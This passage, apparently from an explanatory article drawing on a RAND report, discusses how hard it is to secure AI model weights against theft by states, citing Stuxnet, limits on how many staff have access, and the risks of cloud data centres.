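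The comparison has weaknesses. A signing key fits in a few dozen bytes, and the device that holds it performs one simple operation. A large model fills the memory of many accelerators that must exchange data at high speed, and its developer regularly wants to update it. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind for model weights, and it left open how to copy weights between devices or prevent people from extracting them through the permitted functions.

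Breaches of well-defended organisations support a pessimistic view. Intruders have stolen hacking tools from US intelligence agencies, and the Stuxnet malware reached an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection. According to press reports that RAND cites, a mechanic may have carried it in on a USB device. Stuxnet is an imperfect precedent because its operators needed to get a small program in to sabotage machinery, while someone stealing model weights has to get a large file out. Strict searches and slow outgoing connections make that harder, although a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 140 GB.

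Experts disagreed most about the measures that would most disrupt work and company culture, and much of the disagreement was over how much inconvenience a developer will accept. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, unjustified or impossible. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights under an output limit, up to 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies.

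A purpose-built centre with few users, slow outgoing links and a loyal operator has a plausible chance of keeping weights from a foreign state, though nobody has yet tested one. A public service that runs in ordinary cloud data centres, needs fast connections and changes its software every week has a much worse chance. If the state controls the operator or the territory, even the purpose-built centre offers the developer little protection, because the adversary controls the guards, the locks and the outgoing links.
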